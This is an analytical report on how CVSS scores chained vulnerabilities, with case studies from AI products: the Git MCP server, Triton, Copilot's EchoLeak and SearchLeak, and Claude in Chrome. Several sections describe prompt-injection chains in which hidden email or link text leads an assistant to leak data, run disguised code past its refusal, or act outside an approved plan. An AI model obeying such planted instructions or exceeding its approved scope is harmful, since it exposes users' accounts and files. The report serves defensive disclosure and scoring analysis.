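Cyata reported this on 24 June 2025 through HackerOne, a company that runs vulnerability reporting programmes. The next day the report's status was "informative", a label for reports that contain useful information but call for no immediate fix. According to Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, the researchers then looked for more direct harm and found a third flaw, which let an assistant overwrite files. They also worked out that an assistant with a second tool that writes files could use a newly created repository to run an attacker's code. They sent a second report on 6 July. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July, accepted it in September and committed a fix on 17 December, almost six months after the first report.

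| Part | What it allowed | Role in running code | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted repository creation (CVE-2025-68143) | Turning any folder into a repository | Required link | 6.5, Medium |
| Missing path check (CVE-2025-68145) | Working outside the permitted repository | Required link for reaching other folders | 6.4, Medium |
| Argument injection (CVE-2025-68144) | Overwriting files | None; a separate attack | 6.3, Medium; 7.1, High, in GitLab's database |
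| File-writing tool | Writing files, as intended | Required, but not a flaw | None |
| The combination | Running an attacker's code | Joint effect | None |

SOCRadar, a threat intelligence company, lists the three medium scores together and discusses the flaws as a combination. But the chain that Cyata used to run code includes only two of them. The third, the argument injection, can overwrite files without the other two.

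Those two flaws are closer to being minor on their own than most flaws in famous chains, although their scores of 6.5 and 6.4 are near the top of the Medium band. The severity label also depends on who scores the flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the argument injection at 6.3 (Medium) under CVSS version 4.0, while GitLab rates the same flaw 7.1 (High) under version 3.1. A company that promptly fixes only High and Critical flaws would treat it differently depending on which database it consulted.

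OSV's *mcp-server-git has missing path validation when using --repository flag* (2025) gives the missing path check a vector with high losses of confidentiality and integrity in subsequent systems, but no loss of any kind in the Git server itself. The server is a go-between, so its own data is of little interest to an attacker, and the harm falls on whatever it can reach.

The first triage decision is stronger evidence than any of these scores. Cyata's rejected report already described the missing path check and the unrestricted repository creation, and neither flaw changed between June and July. The second report added a new flaw and the combination, so the combination may not have been the only reason Anthropic reopened the case, but it caused the most serious harm Cyata showed.

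Nobody scored the combination, and it is hard to see who would have, since it spans two servers and one of them was working correctly. Anthropic fixed all three flaws in its Git server. INCIBE describes the fix for the argument injection as a check that rejects values Git could interpret as command options. Removing the ability to create repositories would have stopped the sequence Cyata demonstrated, though an attacker might have found another. The prompt injection that starts the attack has no identifier, and the patch does not address it. Cyata therefore advises users to review which MCP servers they run together. The flaws may also remain in other servers, since SOCRadar reports that many developers use this one as a blueprint for their own.

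### Triton's leak was not minor

The security firm Wiz found an attack chain resembling vLLM's in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, another program for running AI models. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes an attack that begins with "a minor information leak" and ends with a stranger in control of the server.

An unusually large request made Triton return an error message containing the name of a private area of memory. Triton also lets customers share memory with it to avoid sending large amounts of data over the network, but it did not check that the area a customer named belonged to that customer. A stranger with the leaked name could therefore read and change Triton's internal data, and Wiz lists several ways to go from there to running code.

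| Identifier | What it allowed | Severity alone |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23320 | Disclosure of information | High |
| CVE-2025-23319 | Running code, tampering with data, disclosure or a crash | High |
| CVE-2025-23334 | Disclosure through reading outside permitted memory | 5.9, Medium |
| The chain | Control of the server | No combined score; "critical" according to Wiz |

NVIDIA assigned the CVE identifiers. SecurityWeek reported two of the flaws as high severity and one as medium, and BeyondMachines' *Vulnerability chain in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server enables complete AI server takeover* gives the medium flaw a score of 5.9. Wiz does not say which identifier belongs to which step of the attack. But the medium flaw involves reading outside permitted memory, so the error-message flaw that Wiz calls minor is probably CVE-2025-23320, which is rated high severity.

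If so, the Triton chain does not support the claim that scoring flaws one at a time hides dangerous combinations, because a company that fixed every High flaw and postponed every Medium one would have broken the chain. But Wiz reported all the flaws as a chain in May 2025, and the ratings appeared in August, so the analysts knew what the leak made possible when they rated it. A report that described only an error message with an odd name in it might have received a rating closer to the 5.3 for vLLM's leak.

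The attack needed both the leak and the missing check, so fixing either would have stopped it. Without the leak, an attacker could not realistically have guessed the private area's name, which included a long random identifier. Knowing the name would have been useless if Triton had rejected requests for memory that did not belong to the customer. If only one of the final steps had been blocked, an attacker could have switched to another. NVIDIA fixed all three flaws in version 25.07, which it released with its security bulletin on 4 August, 81 days after Wiz's report.

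### Copilot chains with a single score

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's email, files and calendars. The EchoLeak attack, which the security group Aim Labs disclosed in 2025, let an outsider extract that material without the victim clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper on the case, describes three Microsoft defences the attack had to get past: a filter to detect prompt injections, a mechanism that removed suspicious links from Copilot's answers, and a list of approved domains from which the page could load content. The attack evaded the filter and the link removal, then sent the data out through a Microsoft domain on the approved list.

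A year later Varonis, another security firm, found a chain with a similar structure in the same product's search feature. First, Copilot treated the search text in a web address as instructions. Second, it neutralised dangerous content in its answer only after the browser had begun to display it. Third, Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was on the approved list and would fetch an address that an attacker supplied.

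| | EchoLeak (2025) | SearchLeak (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| How instructions reached Copilot | Text that the injection filter missed | Search text in a link |
| How the answer got past checks | A link that the removal mechanism missed | Display before the check had run |
| How the data left | An approved Microsoft domain | Bing, also on the approved list |
| What the victim did | Nothing | One click |
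| Scores for individual links | None | None |
| Score for the whole | 9.3 from Microsoft, 7.5 from the NVD | "Critical" from Microsoft |
| Response | One CVE; fix by Microsoft | One CVE; fix by Microsoft |

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains why each link was necessary. Without the first, an attacker could not get content into Copilot's answer. Without the second, Copilot would have neutralised that content, and without the third, the browser would have blocked the data from leaving. This applies the removal test by reasoning instead of experiment, which is adequate here because two of the three links behave the same way every time, or nearly every time. EchoLeak's links were also required for its route, but how much the filter evasion contributed depends on the filter's miss rate, since a filter that catches most injections will still miss some that were not designed to evade it.

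Varonis writes that each SearchLeak flaw "might seem manageable" alone. That is plausible, but nobody scored the flaws separately, so the claim can't be checked against the records. EchoLeak's filter evasion might not have received a CVE identifier on its own, because the CVE Program advises against treating the bypass of an imperfect filter as a vulnerability. An approved domain that passes data on could look like a configuration choice rather than a flaw.

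The two scores for EchoLeak differ because Microsoft's analysts and the NVD's disagreed about the effects of the whole chain, not about its individual links. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) gives both vectors, which use CVSS 3.1. Its scope metric records whether the damage extends beyond the vulnerable component. Microsoft's analysts decided that it did, and the NVD's decided that it did not. Microsoft also scored the loss of integrity as low, while the NVD scored it as none. Neither difference alone would have taken the score out of the High band, but together they raised it from 7.5 to 9.3, which is Critical.

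Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so it could fix both chains without customers installing anything. The public record for EchoLeak describes the problem as "AI command injection" and does not identify which links Microsoft repaired. The later attack, SearchLeak, suggests that the repair did not cover every approved domain that could carry data out. Varonis recommends that companies review their approved lists for services that fetch addresses on request, and clean a model's output before a browser displays any of it. Varonis had already used the first link of SearchLeak against the consumer version of Copilot, in an attack called Reprompt, and was surprised to find that it worked on the business version.

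More Copilot chains followed in the second half of 2026. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a one-click data theft from the consumer version of Copilot. The United Nations University lists the chain at 8.8 and labels it Critical, although 8.8 falls in the High band. Attackers could also plant instructions in Copilot's memory of the user, and those instructions remained after a password change. Varonis reported the problem in December 2025, and Microsoft released a patch on 18 August 2026.

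*Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, from the security blog Embrace The Red, describes another chain, which combined data theft with planted memories. Microsoft also patched this chain under a single identifier. On 5 December, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, reported three more methods, collectively called ReLeak. Customers can use a single score for a whole chain to judge how bad the attack was, but not to judge what remains if Microsoft has repaired only one part.

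### Claude in Chrome, a chain with no score

Anthropic's Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that lets the Claude model read pages, click and type on a user's behalf. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes an attack that began with instructions hidden in an email. When the user asked for a summary of recent messages, Claude read the instructions and followed them, using a developer tool to run code on the page open in the browser. Claude refused to run code that looked malicious, but the researchers got past this by disguising theirs.

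The extension acts through accounts the user is already logged into. Zenity's researchers used this access to copy a test inbox, share the contents of a Google Drive with an outsider, and take over accounts at Slack, X and Anthropic's own Claude website by intercepting login messages.

The attack required both the hidden instructions and the code tool. Harmless code, such as a pop-up message, could run undisguised, but anything serious had to be disguised. A fourth weakness mattered only for users of the extension's mode in which Claude must propose a plan and get approval before acting. In an earlier threat analysis, Zenity Labs had seen Claude visit a website outside the approved plan. In the later attack, the code tool ran in this mode without separate approval, and the researchers added Google Drive to a plan that a user might well accept.

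Anthropic received two reports about this chain through HackerOne, as it had about the Git server, but they ended differently.

| | Git server | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| First report | Two flaws that exposed files, June 2025 | Hidden instructions could run code on web pages, December 2025 |
| Outcome | "Informative" after one day | "Informative" after one month |
| Second report | Overwriting files and running code, July 2025 | Account takeover, January 2026 |
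| Outcome | Case reopened and accepted | Closed as a duplicate, then ruled ineligible |
| Identifiers | Three | None |
| Scores | 6.3 to 6.5 | None |

HackerOne closed the second Chrome report, which showed the full harm, as a duplicate of the first, which showed much less of it. The label was arguably reasonable, since both attacks depended on the same tool and restricting it would probably have stopped both. But fixing the original normally resolves the duplicate too, and Anthropic closed the original without a fix. Two weeks later Anthropic ruled the second report ineligible for its disclosure programme.

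The products may explain part of the difference. Cyata could point to a setting that the Git server's code ignored. In the extension, the code tool and the logged-in accounts worked as Anthropic had designed them, and the remaining weakness was that the model followed instructions in an email. Zenity's researchers attribute the chain to the design as a whole rather than to a single bug, and they wrote when they published that the attack still worked. The extension remained a target, and Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted it among the AI agents that four research teams broke within ten days in July.

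The Chrome chain has no identifier or score, so any count of vulnerabilities by severity omits it. A survey of CVE records would therefore underestimate how often flaws in AI products combine, and would mainly miss flaws that depend on how a model behaves.

### Leaky error messages and models that carry text

The vLLM and Triton chains both start with an error message that reveals too much. They exploit flaws in the programs around the model and don't depend on how the model behaves. Similar bugs in an ordinary video service could have similar effects. A programmer can remove such a flaw completely, but later code can reintroduce it, as happened at vLLM within a week.

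In the Copilot, Git server and Chrome chains, a model reads text from a stranger and acts on it with the user's access. This lets the stranger's instructions cross a boundary that the stranger could not, such as the one between an incoming email and a company's files. The other links are mostly weak checks on what the model does next. In SearchLeak the check ran too late, and in the Git server nothing enforced the user's setting. A weak check is easy to rate as minor because it does no harm until something tries to get past it. The Git server's missing path check looked roughly that minor in June 2025, when Cyata could show at most that private files reached the model.

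But if a product reads untrusted text, its vendor should expect prompt injection attempts. No vendor has yet made a model immune to them, so an attacker can already combine prompt injection with any weak check placed behind the model. An analyst who assumes the model will only ever follow its user will score the weak check too low. With vLLM's leak, the analyst would first have to find out whether the vulnerable decoder is still there, whereas a model that reads strangers' email is exposed to prompt injection from the day the product ships.

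## How CVSS scores a chain, and what its critics say

CVSS has no metric for what a flaw contributes to a chain. FIRST designed the system to rate vulnerabilities individually, and it covers combinations in section 3.6, "Vulnerability Chaining", of its User Guide for version 4.0. FIRST describes chaining there as guidance for analysts and "not a formal metric". Its *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* already had a section with the same title.

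An analyst who scores a chain must identify the vulnerabilities in it and should list each one's score beside the chain's score, for instance in the disclosure notice. The analyst may also name general types of vulnerability that attackers often chain with the one being assessed, or describe the preconditions an attack needs. FIRST suggests naming types because this warns users without pointing attackers to new opportunities. Alternatively, the analyst may publish a full, machine-readable list of the specific vulnerabilities that attackers combine with the assessed vulnerability, or very probably would.

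The analyst may also calculate a combined score when attackers can exploit one vulnerability only after meeting a precondition, such as exploiting another one first. The combined vector takes the least restrictive values for the five exploitability metrics, which describe the attack, and the most severe values for the six impact metrics.

Microsoft scored the EchoLeak chain in Copilot but not its individual links, while the Triton flaws each received a score but there was none for the chain they formed.

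### FIRST's example with two flaws

FIRST illustrates the combined score with two invented vulnerabilities. Vulnerability A lets someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. Vulnerability B lets a stranger run code over the network if a user of the machine takes part passively, for example by opening a page, but the damage is small. Exploiting B gives the stranger the local access that A requires, so Chain C is B followed by A.

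| Metric | A | B | C (B, then A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Local | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | Low | Low |
| Attack requirements (AT) | None | None | None |
| Privileges required (PR) | Low | None | None |
| User interaction (UI) | None | Passive | Passive |
| All three impacts on the vulnerable system (VC, VI, VA) | High | Low | High |
| All three impacts on subsequent systems (SC, SI, SA) | None | None | None |
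| **Score** | 8.5, High | 5.3, Medium | 8.7, High |

The first five metrics of C come from B, and the impact metrics come from A. FIRST gives the 8.5 score for A's vector elsewhere in the guide but doesn't score B or C. The scores for B and C were worked out by hand from the lookup table in FIRST's calculator, which the Linux distribution Debian carries in a Python translation.

The calculator sorts the metrics into groups and gives each group a level, with 0 as the most severe. The levels form a six-digit code that identifies one of the 270 sets of vectors that FIRST's experts ranked. B's code is 102201, and that set has a score of 5.3 in the table. A and C share the code 100200. The highest score in that set is 8.7, and nothing in C's vector lowers its score from there.

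A scores slightly less because it is two steps, out of a possible four, below the top of the set on attack vector, privileges and user interaction. The next set down on those metrics scores 7.0. The method, which Debian's *cvss4.py* implements, therefore takes half the gap between 8.7 and 7.0 and averages it with the deductions for three other groups of metrics, which are all zero here.

Deduction for A = (2/4 × (8.7 − 7.0) + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.2125

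Score of A = 8.7 − 0.2125 = 8.4875, which rounds to 8.5

This matches the score FIRST gives for A. Readers can check B and C by entering their vectors in NVD's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Calculator*.

The chain scores only 0.2 more than A, although B opens the attack to anyone on the internet, not just people with accounts. The two vectors fall in the same set because A requires an account, C requires a victim instead, and FIRST treats these requirements as comparable. The combined score matters more for B, which is rated Medium alone but High as part of the chain. A company that fixes everything rated High would fix A anyway, which would break the chain. It would have a reason to hurry with B only if it saw the combined score or if A were hard to fix.

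### Which obstacles an attacker still faces

FIRST's wording doesn't quite match its example. Read literally, "least-restrictive" means choosing the easier value for each metric separately. B needs a user to take part and A doesn't, so the chain would get `UI:N` and score 9.3, which is Critical. But the example correctly keeps B's `UI:P`, because B still fails if no user takes part. FIRST seems to mean that the analyst should take all the exploitability values from the first link.

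That reading can go wrong in a different way. Suppose exploiting A also meant getting past ASLR, which hides where a program's data is in memory. A's attack complexity would then be High. Copying B's values would still give the chain 8.7, but B doesn't help the attacker get past ASLR, so the chain's attack complexity should also be High, which lowers its score to 7.7.

A sounder rule would drop an obstacle from the score only when an earlier link removes it. In FIRST's example, B gives the attacker the local access and privileges that A requires, so the chain's score drops both restrictions but keeps B's requirement for user interaction. Under this rule, low attack complexity was right for the vLLM chain, because the leak had largely defeated ASLR. GitHub's score of 9.8 in February 2026 combined the leak's exploitability values with a full loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability.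 FIRST's rule would produce the same score, although GitHub published it as the score of a single vulnerability.

### How far to follow the consequences of one flaw

Before scoring a chain, an analyst has to decide where the effects of each flaw end. In section 3.3 of the guide, FIRST tells analysts to count a reasonable final outcome that they are confident an attacker can achieve. Its example is a web server that reveals the administrator's password to anyone who sends it a certain request. An attacker might use the password to take over the machine, but the analyst doesn't know whether there is anywhere to enter it, and so records only a serious loss of confidentiality.

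FIRST gives this case a score of 8.8, but the vector printed with it lists a loss of availability instead of what the text describes, evidently by mistake. The calculator's method gives 8.7 for the values in the text. Also counting a full loss of integrity and availability would raise the score to 9.3.

In a second example, an operating system reveals the same password to someone with an ordinary account on the machine. This person can log out and back in as the administrator, so the analyst counts all three losses. The resulting vector is the same as vulnerability A's, with a score of 8.5.

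The same leaked secret can therefore get a different impact score depending on what the analyst knows about the attacker's next step. Without the limit, analysts would score every leak by the worst use anyone could imagine for it, and the scores would no longer separate serious leaks from trivial ones. But a leak reported without the attacker's next step will get a lower score, even if that step is possible.

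GitHub's score of 5.3 for vLLM's address leak in June is consistent with this limit, because it covers only the loss of the address. GitHub used version 3.1. With the corresponding choices in version 4.0, the leak alone scores 6.9 and the full attack scores 9.3. The gap between them is 2.4 points, down from 4.5 in version 3.1, but the leak is still rated Medium.

An analyst could argue that prompt injection is not a speculative next step for an AI product that reads text from strangers. FIRST's rule would then allow the analyst to score a weak check behind the model on the assumption that an attacker may already control the model. FIRST doesn't discuss this case, and a vendor could reply that the injection is a separate flaw.

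### Damage to another system is not a chain

The metrics for subsequent systems record damage outside the system that has the vulnerability, but only damage from a single flaw. Section 3.7 of the guide gives the example of a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one. If a vulnerability in the virtual machine lets an attacker delete files on the real computer, the analyst records an impact on a subsequent system. The real computer needs no defect of its own. In chain C, by contrast, the stranger could cause only B's small losses if A did not exist.

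FIRST's other examples show how narrowly it defines a subsequent system. If an attacker reaches a website's database through a flaw in the website, and the two share credentials, the database is normally part of the vulnerable system. If an attacker crashes a web server, the users who lose access do not count as a subsequent system.

Analysts can still find the boundary difficult. In *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a post on the forum of the wiki program XWiki, a contributor asks how to score cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in a visitor's browser. FIRST treats the browser as a subsequent system. The contributor objects that browsers keep websites strictly apart, so the script stays confined to the website unless it also exploits a second vulnerability in the browser, and thinks analysts should not assume that it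 does. If the contributor is right, an analyst who follows FIRST's example may be scoring one vulnerability as if it were chained to another, without saying so.

An AI assistant connected to email and files raises the same difficulty, because most of the harm it can do is to other systems. For the missing path check in Anthropic's Git server, the subsequent-system metrics record how far the damage reaches, but they do not record that the attack begins with a prompt injection or which other tools the attacker needs.

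### Flaws with no impact, joint effects and odds

FIRST's rule for combined scores works well enough for A and B, because A already has the full impact of the chain and B lets an attacker reach it. The rule works less well for other kinds of combination.

A vulnerability with no impact scores 0, however easy it is to exploit. In Debian's copy of the code, the calculation returns 0 before it applies the lookup table's score. FIRST says, for example, that the score should be 0 for a product that contains a faulty software library but never uses the faulty part. An amplifier that does nothing alone also scores 0. Flaw A in the invented example of expected losses would score 0, even though it raised another attack's success rate from 5% to 60%. FIRST asks analysts to list each vulnerability's score beside the chain's, but a flaw with no impact of its own may not count as a vulnerability, and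 so may have no identifier to list.

The combined vector also cannot contain an impact that none of the flaws has alone. For each impact metric, the rule can be written as

impact of the chain = the most severe of the impacts of its links

If every link has the value None, so does the chain. Two flaws that were harmless separately but gave an attacker full control together would have a combined score of 0. The same attack would get 9.3 if it were scored as a single remote vulnerability that needs no account and no action by the victim. The rule therefore fails for pure joint effects, the combinations an analyst is most likely to miss by looking at each flaw separately.

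CVSS also leaves out likelihood almost entirely. In the specification for version 4.0, FIRST says that attack complexity does not depend on how much time or how many attempts an attack takes. The attack requirements metric comes closer to measuring likelihood, since its value Present covers attacks that may succeed only occasionally or that an attacker may have to launch several times. But the metric has only two values, so an attack that works 5% of the time and one that works 60% of the time could both be scored Present.

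An analyst might decide that a 60% success rate is high enough to count as None. How much that changes the score depends on the other metrics. For a remote attack with full impact that needs no account and no user interaction, changing Present to None raises the score from 9.2 to 9.3. If the attack needs passive user interaction, as chain C does, the same change raises the score from 7.7 to 8.7. An amplifier that makes an attack twelve times as likely to succeed could therefore add a full point, a tenth of a point or nothing.

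Analysts can avoid some of these problems by scoring the whole combination as one vulnerability, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. They can then record whatever the attack achieves, including harm that no single link could cause, though the score still won't help customers judge a partial fix.

### Where a chain's score can be recorded

A combined score is of little use if the software that companies use to rank vulnerabilities never receives it. Version 5.1 of the CVE Program's record format has no field specifically for a chain. A record can hold several sets of scores, each with a free-text description of the scenario it applies to, so an authority could enter a chain's score and explain in the description what it covers. A person would understand the description, but a program that collects scores would probably treat the number as another score for the vulnerability named in the record.

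The NVD assesses the base metrics of each vulnerability but not the metrics for threats or local conditions. FIRST suggests publishing a chain's score in a disclosure notice on a web page. Customers who read the notice will see how the flaws are related, but those who rely on an automated feed may see only separate scores.

### Where the numbers come from

Spring, Hatleback and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University argued in *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018) that FIRST had not justified the formula behind the scores, either formally or with evidence. The formula did arithmetic on values that were only ranks. A network attack is easier to launch than a local one, but that ranking doesn't show how much it should add to a score.

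Version 3.1 has the kind of formula they criticised. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains that the formula assigns a fixed numerical weight to each metric value. For vLLM's leak, the weights are 0.85 for a network attack, 0.77 for low complexity, 0.85 for no privileges, 0.85 for no user interaction and 0.22 for a low loss of confidentiality.

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

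Impact = 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.412

Score = 3.887 + 1.412 = 5.299, which rounds up to 5.3

The whole chain has the same exploitability. A high loss has a weight of 0.56, and the formula combines the three losses as 1 − (1 − 0.56)<sup>3</sup> = 0.915. Multiplying this by 6.42 gives an impact of 5.873. Adding exploitability gives 9.760, which rounds up to 9.8. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but it is not easy to see why the formula uses 8.22, 6.42 and these weights.

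According to FIRST's specification for version 3.1, its working group assigned metric values and severity bands to real vulnerabilities. It then worked with the consulting firm Deloitte to adjust the formula until each combination of values scored within its intended band, or within 0.5 of it. The numbers have no meaning of their own, because FIRST chose them to reproduce the group's judgements. This leaves open whether those judgements were right. A tolerance of 0.5 is also large enough to move a vulnerability from one band to the next.

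Version 4.0 replaced the formula with the experts' ranking. This largely answers the complaint about arithmetic on ranks, although the small adjustments within each set still involve such arithmetic. The CERT Coordination Center's *CVSS v4* represents the new method as decision tables that map the levels of the six metric groups directly to a severity band.

The new scores also have oddities. A change in attack requirements can move the score ten times as much in one set as in another, as the attacks scored 9.2 and 7.7 show, and FIRST's documents do not explain such differences individually. FIRST intends every change of a metric to move the score "where possible", but vulnerability B would still score 5.3 if it exposed a little data and had no effect on integrity or availability. The experts also compared vectors rather than chains. Chain C gets the same 8.7 as any single vulnerability with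 its vector, but nobody has shown that experts would consider the two equally severe.

### How much scorers disagree

Even a well-justified formula would give inconsistent scores if analysts chose different metric values for the same flaw. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues tested whether they do in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024). In an online survey, 196 CVSS users disagreed on specific metrics even for common types of vulnerability. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68% gave different severity ratings to vulnerabilities they had already rated. More training for new analysts might not remove this second kind of inconsistency.

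More recently, the NVD has compared the values chosen by other organisations with those chosen by NIST's own analysts. The three comparisons cited here each cover 40 vulnerabilities and the eight base metrics of version 3.1, or 320 choices. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Patchstack as of 04/02/2026* (2026) shows that Patchstack, a security firm, agreed with NIST on fewer than three-quarters of them. HCL Software agreed less often than Patchstack, according to NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HCL Software as of 11/26/2025* (2025), and VulnCheck agreed on nearly all of its choices, according to NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck as of 01/21/2026* (2026).

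| Scorer | Choices that matched NIST's | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HCL Software | 212 of 320 | 66.3% |
| Patchstack | 228 of 320 | 71.3% |
| VulnCheck | 314 of 320 | 98.1% |

Two organisations can score the same vulnerability very differently. For CVE-2022-40218, Patchstack recorded no loss of confidentiality and low losses of integrity and availability, for a score of 6.5. NIST recorded high losses of confidentiality and integrity, which alone would give at least 9.1. NIST said it chose these ratings because the available information listed no limiting factors. Patchstack may have known of limits that it did not publish, so these figures measure agreement with NIST rather than accuracy. Three organisations are also too few to give an average for the whole catalogue.

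In another example from the HCL Software comparison, the two sides agreed on everything except scope, which in version 3.1 measures whether damage crosses a security boundary. That difference alone moves the score from 4.6 to 5.4. Version 4.0 replaces scope with separate impact metrics for the vulnerable system and subsequent systems, so analysts must state where they think the damage falls. They can still disagree about where one system ends and another begins, as the XWiki question shows.

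Disagreement between analysts matters more for chains because FIRST takes the most severe impact value from any link. One analyst's overestimate therefore carries into the chain's score, while an underestimate may have no effect if another link has a higher value. A chain that spans several vendors may also combine scores from analysts with different habits. Scoring the chain as a whole does not prevent disagreement, since EchoLeak received two different scores.

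### Jailbreaks and other flaws in models

CVSS is a poor fit for some AI flaws. A jailbreak that produces dangerous medical advice, for example, may have none of the impacts that the base metrics record. FIRST's values for the integrity metric concern unauthorised changes to data, and a model can give a bad answer without any change to its data. An analyst could still argue that the jailbreak damages integrity, because FIRST describes integrity as the trustworthiness of information.

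Analysts who agree on what the model did can still give very different scores, depending on how much loss of integrity they record. A remote jailbreak that needs no account and no action by another user scores 0 if the analyst records no loss, 6.9 for a low loss and 8.7 for a high loss.

Version 4.0 does account for physical injury. A vendor can mark a vulnerability as a danger to human safety, but this does not affect the score. A customer can make a similar choice in the environmental metrics, which does affect it. Both use a scale that runs from minor injuries to multiple deaths, so they would not cover non-consensual sexual images. FIRST also intends the customer's version for vulnerabilities that affect a system's integrity or availability, so it is again unclear whether the jailbreak would qualify.

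A model's safeguards also don't fit neatly into either of the two CVSS metrics for obstacles. Attack complexity covers defences that always stop an attacker who doesn't try to get around them. Attack requirements covers conditions that may occasionally let an attack through but whose main purpose is not security. A filter for harmful requests exists for security, yet it may let one through by chance even when the attacker makes no effort to evade it. An analyst could justify either metric, but neither measures how often the filter fails.

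FIRST's advice on software libraries may offer a partial solution. An analyst who scores a flaw in a library assumes a reasonable worst case and explains the assumption. The maker of each product that uses the library then rescores the flaw for that product. A developer could treat a model's susceptibility to prompt injection in the same way. The score might be 0 in a chatbot with no private data or tools and high in an agent that reads email and sends files. It would then reflect what an attacker could achieve in each product, but still not how often attacks succeed.

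FIRST also lets other organisations add separate groups of metrics, provided they do not change the existing metrics and formulas. An added group may change the score. FIRST does not formally approve such extensions, though it offers advice and keeps a list. Its rules would permit a group that recorded what a flaw contributes to a chain. The draft AIVSS, from the security non-profit OWASP, instead raises a CVSS score according to an AI agent's capabilities.

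### FIRST's reply and its effect on first links

Kaspersky's *All about CVSS*, written for the system's twentieth anniversary, reports that people still misuse the scoring rules. FIRST replies to many critics that people rely too heavily on the base score. Version 4.0 introduced labels that show which metrics went into a score: CVSS-B for the base metrics alone, CVSS-BT with threat information, CVSS-BE with local conditions and CVSS-BTE with both. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System SIG* says the working group is still collecting feedback and improving the documents and examples.

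FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* shows companies how to add the missing information, which is useful for those with thousands of unpatched vulnerabilities. The base score assumes that attackers have a working exploit, although fewer than 6% of known vulnerabilities have one. In one example, a vulnerability's score falls from a base of 9.3 to 6.4 after the company accounts for its own defences and the absence of reported attacks.

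Adjusting the score for evidence of exploitation can make the first link of a chain look even less important. Vulnerability B has a base score of 5.3. If its exploit code is public but nobody has reported an attack, its score falls to 2.1. If there is no public exploit either, it falls to 1.3, which is Low. Evidence of real attacks cannot raise the score above 5.3, because the base score already assumes that attacks are happening. B would still score 5.3 even if a company learned that attackers were using it to reach A.

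Environmental metrics are the closest CVSS comes to scoring a flaw according to what else is present. FIRST designed them mainly to account for local defences, which lower a score, but it explicitly allows them to raise one too. A company that ran vLLM with both the address leak and the vulnerable video decoder could set the leak's impact on its own servers to High, which would raise the leak's version 4.0 score from 6.9 to 9.3.

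The company has to know about the other flaw first. A vendor can help by naming the kinds of vulnerability that would make a flaw more serious, which is the least demanding part of FIRST's chaining guidance. For vLLM's leak, it would be enough to say that the leaked address makes memory corruption flaws on the same server much easier to exploit.

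## Whether a low score should still mean a low priority

A company with thousands of unpatched vulnerabilities has to repair them in some order, and severity scores offer an easy way to set it. Low-scored flaws then go to the back of the queue, including those that matter mainly in combination. The argument for moving them forward has four steps:

1. Organisations decide what to repair first by comparing each flaw's score with a threshold.
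2. Attackers combine flaws that fall below the threshold with other flaws.
3. AI has made such combinations cheap to find and build.
4. Organisations should therefore repair low-scored flaws earlier than they do now.

Good evidence supports parts of the first three steps, but the fourth follows from them only if organisations can tell which low-scored flaws to give a higher priority.

### Repairing by score

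In *This week's exploited flaws scored low on CVSS*, Alum (2026) describes the usual rule as patching Critical and High flaws first, saving Medium ones for the monthly update and letting Low ones wait. Some automated tools reserve urgent repairs for scores of 7.0 or above. Alum writes for Suriq, a security vendor, and cites no survey of how many companies follow the rule.

For seven years, US civilian agencies had to prioritise vulnerabilities by severity score. A 2019 directive from CISA gave them 15 days to fix Critical vulnerabilities on internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix High ones, with no deadline for the rest. On 10 June 2026, CISA's directive *BOD 26-04* (2026) replaced those deadlines with ones based on risk. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* that agencies no longer have to use CVSS to set priorities and have until about 7 December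 to meet the new deadlines in every case. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, will make matching rules mandatory by the same date.

The first step therefore describes official US practice until recently, and probably the current practice of many private companies. But companies may not manage to follow their written policies. Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, cites Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, and that the median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days. Many organisations are too far behind to fix even the flaws that attackers are using, whatever scores those flaws have.

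### Two exploited flaws that scored 2.7 and 4.3

VMware ESXi is a program that runs many virtual machines on one physical server. Its maker, Broadcom (2026), published an advisory on 29 July 2026 covering five flaws in VMware products. One of them, CVE-2026-41709, let an administrator perform certain operations without being logged. According to the CVSS 3.1 vector in Intruder's *CVE-2026-41709* (2026), the attack works over the network with low complexity, but the attacker must already have administrator privileges, and the attack causes only a low loss of integrity.

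Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.27 × 0.85 = 1.235

Impact = 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.412

Score = 1.235 + 1.412 = 2.647, which rounds up to 2.7

The 0.27 is the weight for an attack that requires high privileges. An intruder who has taken over an administrator's account already has those privileges. Replacing 0.27 with 0.85, the weight for no privileges, raises the score to 5.3. Even then, the flaw would be rated only Medium, because missing log entries do little damage on their own.

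According to The Hacker News' *China-Linked Hackers Exploited VMware ESX Zero-Day to Reduce Audit Trail Visibility* (2026), the security firm CrowdStrike found that the espionage group Warp Panda had exploited the logging flaw in early 2026. The group usually enters through internet-facing devices and then moves to VMware systems. It used the flaw to hide some of its activity on those systems.

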